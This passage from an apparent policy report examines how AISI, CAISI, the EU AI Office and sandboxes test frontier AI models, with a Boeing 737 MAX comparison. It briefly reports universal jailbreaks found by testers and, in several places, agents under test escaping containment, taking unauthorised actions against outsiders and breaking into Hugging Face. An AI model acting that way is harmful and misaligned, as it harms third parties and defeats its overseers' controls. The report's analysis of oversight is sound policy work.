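The institute's testing has most clearly affected developers' safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response instead of fixing the one weakness. OpenAI said in the same month that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some led to engineering fixes and others to better-trained filters. Both companies were describing their own conduct, but their accounts are more credible because they had to admit to weaknesses.

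Safeguards have become harder to bypass since the institute began testing them. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The experts could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute's advice probably contributed to the improvement, but developers were also improving their safeguards on their own, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

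The Mythos Preview evaluation had no such visible effect on the developer. Anthropic already considered the model too powerful for general release, so the institute's results cannot be why it restricted the model. The institute addressed its practical advice to other organisations, urging them to install security updates and control access to their networks.

Astra is a similar case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity because of its own "Critical" rating of the model. The institute may also have influenced OpenAI in private, but outsiders cannot tell unless OpenAI or the institute publishes what the institute recommended before the launch and what OpenAI then changed.

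The institute's findings can also lead to action elsewhere in government. The NCSC called the "Zero Energy" results a significant step up in capability and told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. It also warned against reading too much into the test, because the simulated network had no security team to notice the attack and respond. The institute can thus help potential victims even when it has no influence over the developer, but a company with old computer systems may need years to act on the advice.

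### The dispute over who tests first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA (*White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

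The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partner countries, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, says the companies had to choose between shutting out the institute and risking the White House's displeasure.

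Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying the model was available only to a group of American organisations while it worked with the US government to extend access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September, but added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the latest development as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

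The White House's request may have been why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but this is uncertain because Bloomberg had earlier reported that the company gave no explanation. The official's claim about a long-standing policy is hard to check. It is consistent with the institute's early access to Astra only if American agencies had reviewed that model first or OpenAI had ignored the policy.

The American argument has some merit. A model that is very good at hacking could expose weaknesses in government systems, and each additional organisation that holds it increases the risk of a leak. The institute's accident in July showed that its precautions had been inadequate, though American companies had similar accidents that summer. But a fixed order of testing leaves the second tester less time. If the American review took 30 days and the developer launched on day 35, the institute would have five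 days to test the model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request within three weeks, so American developers could again give the institute early access without conflict with the White House. Neither the administration nor the two companies had commented when *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, carried the news the next day. The tests published in December are consistent with the report, because OpenAI had by then let the institute examine GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled.

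The dispute showed that the British government could not secure the institute's access to models through good relations with developers alone. The most powerful models the institute tests come mainly from American companies, and an informal request from the US government was enough to put its access in doubt.

### The British law that never came

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After it won, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in November 2024 that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. The bill would also have moved the institute out of his department and made it a more independent public body.

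The government expected to legislate in 2025 but kept postponing the bill. British newspapers reported that ministers did not want to discourage AI companies from investing in Britain or to move too far from the Trump administration, which opposed such rules. The plan lapsed before the government put a bill before Parliament.

Andy Burnham's government has shown more interest in an international agreement. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to promote a global code on AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

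John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the law. Developers can train a model in Britain on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other people's work without permission usually risk a civil claim rather than a criminal charge. A larger problem with Narayan's argument is that it concerns models built in Britain, while the institute mostly tests models built in the United States and available in Britain. Copyright law does not give the institute access to those models.

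At the beginning of December 2026 the institute still described itself as a research organisation within DSIT.

### Should the testers have regulatory powers?

Keeping the institute separate from any regulator makes it easier for developers to be open with it, as they can be with CAISI. If the testers could also fine a company or stop its launch, the company would probably have lawyers check every answer, which would slow tests that are already short of time.

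Separating testing from regulation also protects the quality of the research. Researchers can publish a result such as three successes in ten and explain how uncertain it is. A regulator that wanted to block a model on that evidence would have to defend the decision in court, where the developer's lawyers would point out that the true rate might be only 7%. The regulator might then overstate its evidence or test only what is easy to prove. A legal threshold based on what experts expect from next year's models could also be out of date before it took effect, as the institute's failed prediction about "Zero Energy" suggests.

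In July, the institute's own tests led to unauthorised actions against outsiders. It disclosed them and has since changed its security. If it had also been the regulator for such incidents, it would have had to investigate and judge its own conduct.

The argument for giving the institute legal powers is that voluntary testing is least reliable when the public needs it most, because a developer with an alarming model has the strongest reason to keep testers away or cut the tests short. A company that cooperates can also lose time to competitors that don't, which would no longer happen if every developer had to submit its models. A legal duty could also guarantee a minimum testing period and require the developer to explain in writing what it did about each serious finding.

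Britain could meet much of this concern without making the researchers into regulators. It already separates investigation from regulation in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence and publishes recommendations, but it does not assign blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority decides which rules to enforce. Parliament could give the institute a right of access and leave decisions about a model's release to another body. Developers would be less open than they are now, because that body could act on the institute's findings. But airlines face the same risk, and investigators still obtain the evidence they need.

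Such a law would have limited reach over American developers. Parliament could make access a condition of offering a model to people in Britain, and most developers would probably accept that to stay in the market. The condition would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic was supplying it only to American organisations. If the US government turned its request into a legal ban on sharing models, a developer could not satisfy both governments and would have to launch late in Britain or not at all.

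## When the regulator cannot assess the technology

A regulator that supervises a trial or reviews a model must be able to tell whether the results are sound. This requires specialist staff, competitive pay, computing power, access to the model, secure facilities, and test material that the developer has not seen. A weakness in any one of these can waste the others. Excellent researchers without access to a model have to rely on the developer's description of it, and a team with full access but little computing power may stop a test before finding out what the model can do.

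### Money and staff

The available figures on money and staff measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year from Congress, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Less than a third of AISI's |
| AISI (Britain) | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About 250 in August 2025, including some 90 technical staff |
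| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at its start | About 145, including 35 to 40 or so in the AI safety unit |
| SEDIA (Spain), for its sandbox pilot | No additional money | Existing staff and 40 unpaid advisers |

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although the number of developers with testing agreements has risen from two to five. The Associated Press puts that $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap of almost six to one, because it adds to CAISI's annual funding half of a $10 million government loan that the agency is spending over two years.

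The AI Security Institute reports an annual budget of £66 million, which pays for research as well as testing. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for the extra £120 million, so that sum cannot simply be added to the annual budget.

The EU AI Office has many duties besides testing models, so its total staff is a poor guide to its technical capacity. The Commission told the European Parliament that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Two other reports give slightly lower figures for the unit: 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and 37 in the Croatian outlet tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. AP's *EU to crack down on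 AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is expanding by "an additional 38 people", but that is so close to the unit's size that it may refer to the existing team.

Outsiders think the unit should be several times larger. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, cites the researcher Théophile Touzet, who puts the unit's staff at around 35, and gives the likely need as more than 150. In November 2025 the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). The office's total staff grew by only about 20 between that autumn and the following summer.

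Britain has the largest team but no legal power over developers, while the EU has strong powers and a small team. The American body, CAISI, has neither Britain's staff nor the EU's powers, although most of the leading developers are American.

### Pay, computing power and test material

The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars a year. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that some candidates took other jobs while the Commission spent months processing their applications. The office also hires only EU citizens and tries to balance nationalities. AISI can pay more than the usual civil-service rate and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

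AISI has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of shared public computing equipment, which does not add to its annual budget. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber capabilities and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Running 3,000 tests at $429 each, the cost per run that AISI recorded on its "Zero Energy" network, would use about 13% of CAISI's annual appropriation.

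Only the AI Office can order a developer to provide access to a model. SEDIA's pilot did not cover the models the products were built on.

Secure facilities protect a model from theft and let testers use classified information. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing. The facilities also have to keep an AI agent from reaching the internet during a test, and AISI's accident in July 2026 shows that even a well-funded institute can fail to contain the agents it tests.

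A regulator needs its own tests, because a developer may have trained its model on published tests and their answers. AISI builds its own simulated networks, and CAISI has worked with a company on a chemistry test. The AI Office pays outside groups to develop tests, while SEDIA relied mainly on its checklists.

### What happens when capacity is short

A regulator that cannot run tests has to depend on the company's results, as the CFPB did when it reported figures that Upstart had produced about its own lending model. Even an honest company may choose a comparison that makes its product look better. The US road-safety agency, by contrast, crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the results and shares the data with the public, as the Associated Press points out.

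A regulator that is short of staff may also review a product too late or too superficially. Transformer reports that CAISSI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the June export controls took it offline, and that its findings had little influence on the decision. Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISSI had found. The difference suggests that CAISSI's review was less thorough, but companies choose which findings to publish and could not publish classified ones. CAISSI has also found serious weaknesses in other models.

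Paperwork can take the place of testing because an official with no technical training can check whether a document exists. The AI Office first used its formal powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers requests for information about the safety of their models (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Requests for documents are a reasonable first step and can expose a careless developer. But if the Office lacks the staff to test the models afterwards, developers will learn to write better documents without necessarily making their models safer.

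The last danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Capture can result from a lack of expertise as well as from bribery. Officials who learn how a technology works only from the company's engineers may gradually adopt the company's view of which risks matter. The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX documented in unusual detail how dependence on a company can weaken a regulator.

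### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers on it. It has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work because it cannot employ experts on every component. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing chose and paid the employees who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the programme, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

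The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed and move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. During development, it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could activate repeatedly if that sensor was wrong.

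False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. Aviation authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the FAA did not let it return to service until November 2020.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor addition to an existing system. FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had later made the software more powerful, but key certification engineers did not.

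In a September 2020 report, the House transportation committee examined the conflict of interest facing Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Several of the authorised employees knew of the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported possible undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

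The FAA's engineers lacked information that Boeing held, and their managers did not always support them when the engineers knew enough to object. Hiring more experts would have helped with the first problem but might have done little about the second.

Ending delegation would also have required about 10,000 more FAA employees and $1.8 billion, the agency's acting head told senators in March 2019. Manufacturers' employees had helped certify aircraft for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation does not always fail. It failed here on new and powerful software, the kind of system the FAA most needed to assess independently.

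Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign advisers these employees can speak to directly. The Act forbids managers to interfere with the employees' work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. For new safety-critical features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on those features. Congress also authorised money for more specialists.

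These changes dealt with design, but Boeing still had manufacturing problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft again.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FAA had a mandatory process to delegate, but American developers of frontier models face no such process, so their own tests take the place of legally required ones. The first American reform would be to require testing that a regulator could then perform or delegate.

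Aviation has agreed standards. Engineers design critical systems so that a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and they can break that target down into failure rates for individual parts. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for how likely a language model is to help someone build a weapon. Even a well-funded AI regulator would therefore find it harder to decide whether a model had passed.

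Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, was supposed to work because they had written its rules. More honesty from Boeing would have given the FAA much of what it needed. But even a completely honest AI developer can overlook a dangerous capability, because developers train frontier models without specifying most of their abilities and may discover some of them only after release.

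Accidents are easier to learn from in aviation than in AI. Investigators can recover the flight recorders, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. If someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, investigators may never find out, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. But developers can withdraw or repair a model on their own servers within hours, while the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months.

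Boeing's case is a good guide to the conflict of interest that arises when a company's employees act for its regulator. But how much testing an AI regulator needs depends on technical problems that aviation does not have, so the case is little help on that question.

### Higher pay, secondments and shared expertise

Higher salaries are the most direct remedy. If CAISSI hired 50 specialists and paid each $200,000 a year above the normal federal rate, the supplement alone would cost $10 million, as much as its whole appropriation from Congress. A House bill would give CAISSI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop.

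Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods of public service. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offers positions for guest researchers and collaborations with non-profit groups. Temporary staff bring recent knowledge and may accept a lower salary for a year or two. But someone who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to offend it, and the regulator loses much of what that person knows when they leave. A waiting period before temporary staff return to industry would reduce this conflict of interest but make the job less attractive.

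Regulators can also share experts. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps the Commission with cyber risks, and Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model, Pisonero Hernández reports. CAISI and AISI have an agreement to share research and model testing. Sharing is especially useful to small countries, which may need a specialist in biological weapons for only a few weeks a year. But they may have to wait during an emergency, when every authority wants the same people. Shared experts also cannot replace staff who know the field where the AI is used. A specialist in cyberattacks may be unable to tell whether a tool treats applicants for nursing jobs fairly.

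### Buying tests: DualChem and the European contracts

In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company that builds AI tests and supplies training data, published a chemistry test called DualChem. Scale developed it with CAISSI under a February 2025 research agreement. The test's 600 questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and making substances. Experts chose questions that someone could ask for a good or a bad purpose, because older tests mostly used openly harmful requests (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

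Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how risky a question was often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they identified that someone could misuse the information. Contrary to what Scale's researchers had expected, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

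With 600 questions, the 95% margin of error on the best score is about four percentage points, so the test can measure performance on questions like these fairly precisely. It cannot directly measure how much the model would help a beginner make a chemical weapon, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who use the model with similar people who don't, on a safe but comparable task.

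Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The company also has a conflict of interest. It sells data and services to AI developers, and one developer, Meta, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. Scale also told FedScoop that it could easily build similar tests in any other field the government cares about, so it gains if the government sees many risks that need testing. There is no public evidence that these interests affected DualChem. CAISSI chose to test chemistry, and Scale says that the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions. CAISSI could reduce the remaining risk by having independent chemists check a sample of the questions and by running the test itself.

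The EU buys a wider range of services. In May 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth €9 million (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six contracts, five of them for specific risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It will describe possible attacks, provide tests and assess frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

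One member of that group, SecureBio, had already won a contract from CAISSI for biological tests, according to its own announcement (SecureBio, 2026). A common supplier saves money and makes results easier to compare across countries, but if it misjudges how an attacker would work, the mistake could affect both governments. Each government still needs a few experts of its own who can question what it buys.

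### Private testers and compulsory audits

Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 companies that had deployed AI applications with 16 private testing firms, according to Jalakas in *A small market can be a competitive advantage*. Singapore also hopes AI testing will become an industry of its own with customers abroad.

The pilot's organisers published their findings in May 2025. Participants first had to work out which risks mattered for each application, since a general safety test could miss the errors that would harm a particular hospital or bank. Suitable test data rarely existed, so they often had to create it. Testers sometimes had to examine the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Many used a language model to grade the answers, which saved time, but people had to check the grades.

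The pilot offered practical lessons about method, but it could not show whether private testers find most serious faults, because no second team tested every application for faults the first had missed. It also examined applications rather than the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. If the law required testing, costs would rise, and so would conflicts of interest, because companies that pay their own testers could choose less thorough ones.

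Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of developers, while California's AB 1405 concerns the auditors. Under its 2025 text, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct. The Great American AI Act would combine the two approaches at federal level. As Transformer describes the draft, CAISSI would license and oversee private organisations that audit models, and frontier developers would have to use one but would not have to follow its recommendations.

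Making audits compulsory prevents a developer from avoiding scrutiny altogether. A register of auditors helps a regulator exclude dishonest ones, but does little to identify weak ones unless someone examines their work. Auditors can also have a financial reason not to displease their clients. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audited and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

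An AI regulator would need similar powers over auditors, including the right to repeat some of their tests. It could also assign auditors to developers and collect the fees itself, so that an auditor would not lose a client by reporting problems. Overseeing auditors would take fewer staff than testing every model in-house, but those staff would need to be at least as skilled as the auditors they checked.

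### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could watch a developer train and test a model over several months. They might notice a problem that tests shortly before release would miss, or stop an experiment before it harmed someone.

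The July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during one of OpenAI's tests, shows why an evaluator on the premises would be valuable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear how European enforcement applied to the incident, because the AI Act has an exemption for testing before release. An on-site evaluator could have examined the plan for isolating the agents before the test began, though it is impossible to know whether they would have spotted the weakness that the agents later used.

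Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Even without that pressure, evaluators who share an office with the company's engineers for a year may come to trust them too much. The Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf had a stronger conflict of interest, because Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better arrangement. It stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, pays them, and normally moves them after no more than seven years. An AI regulator could similarly employ the evaluators, guarantee their access, and let them report a danger without the developer's permission. It would have to find highly skilled people willing to work under these rules and clear them to see valuable trade secrets. With their current staff, the AI Office and CAISI would have to give up much of their other work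 to place small permanent teams in several laboratories.

### Do sandboxes teach regulators?

Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, lists better policy among the main benefits of a sandbox. It also cites a World Bank warning that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

There is some evidence that sandboxes improve policy. Malaysia's central bank changed its rule on identity checks after a trial, Spain published guidance after its pilot, and the MHRA contributed lessons from the AI Airlock to a national review. These examples show that regulators used trials to make decisions, but not how much technical skill their staff gained or whether training without a sandbox would have taught them as much.

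Researchers could measure directly whether sandbox trials teach staff to find faults in AI systems. Before a sandbox opened, its staff could examine several systems in which independent researchers had planted faults, such as a test set that overlapped with the training data. A year later, they could examine similar systems with new faults. If they found many more faults than before, and more than officials at an authority without a sandbox, the trials had probably taught them something useful.

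How much officials learn from a trial would depend on what they already know. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that firms need prior knowledge to recognise and use new knowledge from outside. The same applies to regulators. Suppose a company reports that its diagnostic tool detects 97% of cancers. An experienced official will ask how the company chose the scans, whether it had trained the tool on any of them, and how often the tool raised false alarms. An official who does not know to ask these questions may remember only the 97%, and will leave the trial more confident without understanding the tool much better.

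Marcelin warns that some national authorities in the EU may receive more resources than others. If so, a sandbox could widen the gap between them, because the better-staffed authorities would learn more from each project. A country with few specialists could send its officials to work in another country's sandbox, or run a shared one, before opening its own. At a minimum, its staff should be able to recalculate the main error rate from a company's raw results and explain any difference from the company's figure.

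## Could a sandbox host pre-release testing of a frontier model?

Even an authority with enough skilled staff would need a procedure for testing a frontier model before release, and sandboxes already have one. But there is no public record of a sandbox in Europe, Britain or Utah examining an unreleased frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The table compares the main schemes as of early December 2026.

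| Scheme | System or model | Who may enter | What the firm gains | How long it takes | Who runs the tests | What the authority publishes | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Financial products, including AI systems | Firms with an innovative product ready for testing | Advice, a restricted licence, sometimes a waiver | About six months | The firm | Entry criteria and some general results | Yes, by refusing a licence the product needs |
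| EU national sandboxes | AI systems | Providers of new or substantially changed systems | Advice and protection from fines | Up to three months for a decision, then no fixed limit | Mainly the firm | Annual reports; exit reports only if both sides agree | It can suspend the trial, but firms do not need its approval to launch |
| Spain's pilot | High-risk AI systems | 12 systems from just over 40 applications | Training, advice and help with documents | About 14 months | The firm | 16 guides | No |
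| AI Airlock | AI medical devices | A few makers in each round | Help with designing tests | About a year per phase | The firm | Programme and case-study reports | Not through the Airlock, though medical-device law still applies |
| Utah's agreements | AI systems | Companies that a state rule hinders | Relief from the rule | Up to 12 months, with extensions to three years | The firm, with state audits | The agreements and some results | Yes, by ending relief the product needs |
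| SANDBOX Act (US bill) | AI products | Companies that a federal regulation hinders | A waiver | Two years, with renewals up to ten | The firm | Reports to Congress | An agency can refuse a waiver, but the president's science office can overrule it |
| AI Growth Lab (British plan) | AI products | Undecided | Suspended or adjusted rules | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Officials could stop a trial |
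| CAISSI agreements | Models | Developers that sign an agreement | Findings on weaknesses and a contact in government | No published period | CAISSI and other agencies | Few recent results | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Developers that volunteer | Help in preparing trusted partners for the release | Up to 30 days | The NSA and other agencies | The order, but not the detailed framework | No |
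| AISI | Models | Developers that agree | Findings on weaknesses | Often days or weeks before release | AISI | Many evaluation reports | No |

The FCA and Utah can stop a product because the firm needs a licence or an exemption from them. A frontier developer needs neither from CAISI or AISI, so they can give it useful findings but cannot stop a release by withholding approval. The European Commission has the power to withdraw a model, but that power is not part of the sandboxes.

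### The case for hosting

A sandbox has a legal basis, an agreed plan, confidentiality rules, stopping conditions and an exit report. A voluntary testing agreement may include some of these, but no law requires it to include any. The case for using a sandbox to host pre-release testing is that such testing needs all five, and that adapting an existing procedure is easier than inventing a new one.

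Testing that has a legal basis depends less on which government is in power. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their US agreements in 2026 to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The EU's sandboxes are based on a law that no single government can rewrite.

But the AI Act does not yet cover unreleased models. It limits sandboxes to AI systems, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping until they reach the market, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out. A developer cannot keep this exclusion by calling a public release a "beta", since even free supply can count as placing a model on the market. Lawmakers would therefore have to extend the sandboxes to models or create a separate sandbox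 under another law. According to the recitals on Europalov's page, the implementing regulation leaves room for sandboxes under other legislation.

Of a sandbox's features, the sandbox plan would probably improve the tests most. In an EU sandbox, the plan covers the project's objectives, its safeguards and the support each authority will provide. The participant learns these terms before it enters. For a frontier model, the plan could also specify the version to be tested, access to a copy without safeguards, the computing budget and a minimum number of days for testing.

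How much the testers can learn depends on these details. On AISI's "Zero Energy" network, a typical run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. Reserving 20 days and enough computing power for ten copies at a time would allow about 110 runs. If none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, by the 3/*n* rule.

Confidentiality matters because testers may see trade secrets, unpatched weaknesses and model answers that would help an attacker. EU law requires sandbox authorities to protect the information they obtain. This duty adds little to the case for hosting tests in a sandbox, because developers already share unreleased models with AISI and CAISI, and a contract can also protect secrets.

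Stopping conditions look more valuable. newmoney reports that the EU's implementing regulation requires authorities to suspend a project if tests reveal serious and irreparable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. AISI has no comparable power. But if a sandbox ended its tests of a frontier model, the developer could leave and release the model the next day. By contrast, if Utah ends its agreement with Doctronic, the company can no longer let its AI system renew prescriptions, because state law otherwise forbids it. A stopping condition for frontier models would protect the public only if the law made release depend on completing the tests.

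An exit report would be useful because outsiders often cannot learn what a developer changed after a test. It could record the version, the tests, the findings and the developer's response to each serious finding. But outsiders might not see it, because the EU's current rules require the developer's consent for publication.

AISI and a developer could put a plan, a confidentiality clause and a final report into a contract without any sandbox. Only a secure legal basis and the power to delay a release require legislation, and today's sandboxes provide neither for frontier models. The case for hosting is therefore a strong argument for copying the sandbox's procedure, but a weaker one for sending frontier models to existing sandboxes.

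### The case against, and the replies

A sandbox normally limits harm by capping the number of customers, as with the 500 in the mortgage chatbot's trial. But a general model can harm people who have never used it, for example when a criminal uses it to attack a hospital.

This is a good reason not to try out a dangerous model on customers, but in pre-release testing the testers can be the only users. The sandbox would contribute its plan and its reports rather than its cap on customers. However, testers cannot observe future harm and must infer it from what the model can do. A gradual release to selected organisations would add some evidence from ordinary use, but a bank using the model to repair its software would not show how a criminal would use it.

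Large developers also need little help with compliance because they employ lawyers and safety researchers. The EU's sandboxes aim to resolve legal uncertainty and give priority to small companies. A frontier developer might take up scarce specialists' time and learn nothing it could not have found out itself.

Frontier developers face some legal uncertainty. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Commission can now fine them under the AI Act. The Act does not say how many attempted attacks are enough when they test a model, so a developer might value an official answer before launch. The public also has an interest in the test, even if the developer does not, because the authority learns what is about to reach the market. EU authorities may charge large companies the actual cost, so taxpayers need not subsidise them. Fees would not solve the shortage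 of specialists' time, so frontier developers would need a separate queue and a dedicated team of testers.

A third objection is that voluntary entry misses developers who are unwilling to take part, and they may have the most to hide. Moving the tests from AISI to a sandbox would not change this. Even a developer that generally cooperates can withhold one model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

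Making the tests compulsory for models above a certain threshold would meet the objection. The scheme would then be a mandatory review that used a sandbox's procedure, and it would need the safeguards of any compulsory power, such as clear criteria and a right to challenge decisions. A voluntary scheme could still be useful in the meantime, because officials could practise on the models of willing developers before they had to judge the others.

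Finally, a developer could advertise its exit from the sandbox as an approval. Under the implementing regulation's recitals, neither participation nor exit amounts to approval, but customers are unlikely to read them. The Regulatory Review reports that critics worry sandboxes create a façade of legitimacy without adequately addressing systemic risk. A misleading claim of approval could do more harm for a model than for a single product, because every company that built on the model could repeat it.

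The law could forbid developers to use the test in advertising, as Austria forbids sandbox participants to present their participation as a seal of quality. It could also require developers to describe the result precisely, for example as "testers failed to bypass the biological safeguards in 100 attempts, and did not test for cyberattacks", because "government-tested" suggests that the model is safe. Such rules would not stop investors and customers from treating admission itself as a good sign, as investors seem to have done with the FCA's sandbox. Requiring every developer above the threshold to take part would largely solve this problem, because admission would no longer distinguish one developer from another.

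### How long would a developer wait?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a capabilities index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model typically led the index for about seven weeks before another overtook it. Delaying a release by a few weeks can therefore take away much of a developer's time in first place.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and could release it that day. It first considers an EU sandbox, assuming the law now admits models. The authority takes the full three months to decide on the application. The developer and the authority then need four weeks to agree on a plan, about as long as at the FCA. The tests take another 30 days, which brings the total to 150 days.

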